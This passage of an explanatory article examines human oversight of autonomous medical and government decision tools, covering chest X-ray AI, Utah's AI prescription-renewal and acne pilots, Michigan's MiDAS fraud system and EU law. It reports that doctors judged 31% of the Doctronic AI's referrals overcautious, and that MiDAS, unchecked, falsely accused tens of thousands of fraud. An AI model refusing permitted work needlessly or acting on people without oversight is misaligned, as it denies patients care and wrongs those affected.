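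The trial did not compare the tool with what these patients would otherwise have had, which for many of them would have been no eye examination.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It sends all other X-rays to a person. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Louis Plesner and colleagues tested it on X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal images (99.1%), including 616 of the 617 that showed something critical. The radiologists' original reports had identified only 72% of the abnormal images, probably in part because radiologists leave out findings that don't matter for the patient.

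The tool achieved this by clearing very few images. It would have reported 130 as normal, 120 of them correctly, so about one in 13 of its automatic reports would have been wrong. Those 120 were 28% of the normal images and 8% of all images, so the tool would save radiologists a modest amount of work. One critical miss in 617 is also compatible with a true rate of almost 1%.

In a later study with a different tool, Plesner's team found that AI could clear up to 53% of unremarkable X-rays while missing fewer critical findings than radiologists' reports did. But Plesner said the AI's mistakes were on average more serious for the patient than the radiologists'. He thought this was probably because radiologists read an image with the patient's situation in mind. The AI could still cause less total harm, since that depends on the number of mistakes as well as their severity.

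### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, a company called Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions. State and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months, with a possible extension.

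A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine. The system checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. The original list of drugs it may renew has 192 entries, from vitamins and antihistamines to blood thinners and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

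The agreement reduces human checks in stages. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If none of the first 250 patients has a serious error, the true rate could still be 1.2%. If none of the 1,250 does, it could still be 0.24%, or about one patient in 400. The first 250 patients would also average only 1.3 per drug if each took one drug, so the test could hardly detect a fault that affects only flecainide. The agreement names benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks for them.

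Other accounts describe the stages differently. At the launch, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be a much stronger test. Seven months later, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second stage, which would be a much weaker test.

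A doctor still had to approve every renewal at that point. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

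State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state prepared for its medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This benchmark is sensible and more informative than the 99.2% agreement that Doctronic reported from its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, which involved a different task. But agreement is a limited measure of safety, because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about fainting spells, the doctor reading its summary might never learn of them and so agree with the wrong answer.

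In response to some of these weaknesses, the state has started an independent evaluation, and the slides list better access to patients' health records among the improvements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) had examined whether to make such access a condition of the pilot. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to manipulation by users, and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

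The absence of serious incidents is good news, but it reflects the AI and the doctors working together, so it shows little about how the AI would do alone. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals because doctors had found many of its referrals overcautious. That might well help patients, but the version acting alone would then be less cautious than the one doctors had checked, and the extra approvals would come from the cases the AI had found most doubtful.

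Many doctors objected to the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program. State officials refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). They wrote that later stages would be checked by reviews after issue and random sampling, and that each stage would begin only if the AI had proved safe in the one before. They did not say how few errors would count as safe. Michelle Mello of Stanford University found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She also warned that vendors can change a tool substantially after its approval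 without the same scrutiny. The state has since updated the terms on liability.

In the latest news, on 4 November 2026, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the program but dropped two drugs from the list. By then the state had approved three more health pilots, all with staged review (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026), and had brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

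One of the new pilots, from Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI writes new prescriptions, though only for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% a month. If the first 500 cases show no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. That is weaker evidence than Doctronic would have after 1,250 such cases, but it is arguably enough because the likely harm from a wrong acne cream is peeling skin. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews, so the company isn't checking its own work.

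### Michigan's fraud system

From October 2013 until August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. MiDAS compared people's claims with their employers' reports, which gave earnings for a whole quarter. It could spread those earnings evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost her job and truthfully reported no income afterwards. Spread over the quarter, her earnings came to $500 a week, so her later reports of no income looked false, whereas a clerk would have asked when she lost her job.

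MiDAS sent its questions to online accounts that many people no longer used and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Robert Charette reports the results of the state's later review in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018). Of 40,195 accusations MiDAS made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong, which is still far too many. Human involvement may have prevented many false accusations, although the two sets of cases probably differed in other ways.

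MiDAS often appears in lists of AI failures, but it may not have been a learned tool in any important sense. The state had bought some fraud-detection software, but as far as public records show, the false accusations came mainly from rules that people had written. The case is therefore poor evidence about how learned tools go wrong and much better evidence about what happens when an agency acts on a tool's output without checking it.

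With 85% of accusations wrong, a clerk who checked 20 of them in a silent trial would have found about 17 mistakes in a few days, so the agency wouldn't have needed 150,000 test cases to find this fault. Appeals failed as a safeguard because many people never saw the notice. The agency had also cut about a third of its staff, which made it harder to return to reviewing cases by hand.

### What European law requires

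Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The category covers many tools for credit scoring, hiring, policing and public benefits, and many medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

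For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities. The oversight needed depends on the risk, the context and how independently the system operates. A tool that reports normal X-rays by itself could probably comply if hospital staff monitored it and were able to overrule it and shut it down.

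These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, bars organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects by automated means alone, unless the person consents, a contract requires it or a law permits it. If the basis is consent or a contract, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank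 therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign whatever the score implies.

Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that the human overseer must catch. A company could meet the letter of Article 14 by giving a well-trained employee a stop button, without knowing whether that employee would notice a strange error.

### The cost of a check and the cost of leaving it out

A human check can do harm when too few people are available to do it. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an autonomous AI eye test during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone offered the AI test had an eye exam, compared with 22% of the others. Requiring a specialist to read each image before giving a result would have made the test much less convenient. A tool that misses 13% of cases may prevent more blindness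 than referrals that most patients don't follow up.

Doctronic makes the same argument about prescriptions. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that missed medicines cause 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. He has a commercial interest in these figures, and renewals are only part of that difficulty, but running out of heart medicine while waiting for a doctor's signature is a real danger. Where a tool is much more accurate than its checker, the checker may also introduce more errors than they fix.

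But a fault in a tool that acts alone repeats in every similar case until somebody notices. Acting by itself, MiDAS wronged about 34,000 people in Michigan, whereas a harsh clerk could have wronged a few hundred. The prediction fault that sent Waymo's cars past stopped school buses also repeated, though it has done much less harm so far.

Suppose that, in the opening example, a person reviews every case. The reviewer catches half of the tool's rare errors but turns another 1% of its answers into ordinary errors, and the delay adds 0.02 units of harm per case. In total, the check adds 0.03 units of harm per case. If a rare error does 1,000 units of harm, catching half of these errors prevents 0.05 units per case, so the check is worth having. If a rare error does 200 units, the check prevents only 0.01 and makes things worse. The check breaks even when a rare error does 600 units of harm.

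People who agree on every measured error rate could therefore still disagree about whether a human check is needed, because the answer depends on a rare error that the test probably didn't include. An organisation can sometimes avoid that argument by limiting the harm a single error can do, as repeating the eye test every year does. Utah could do something similar by letting the AI renew riskier drugs for 30 days at a time instead of 90. An unsafe renewal would then come up for review after one month instead of three, however often such renewals happen.
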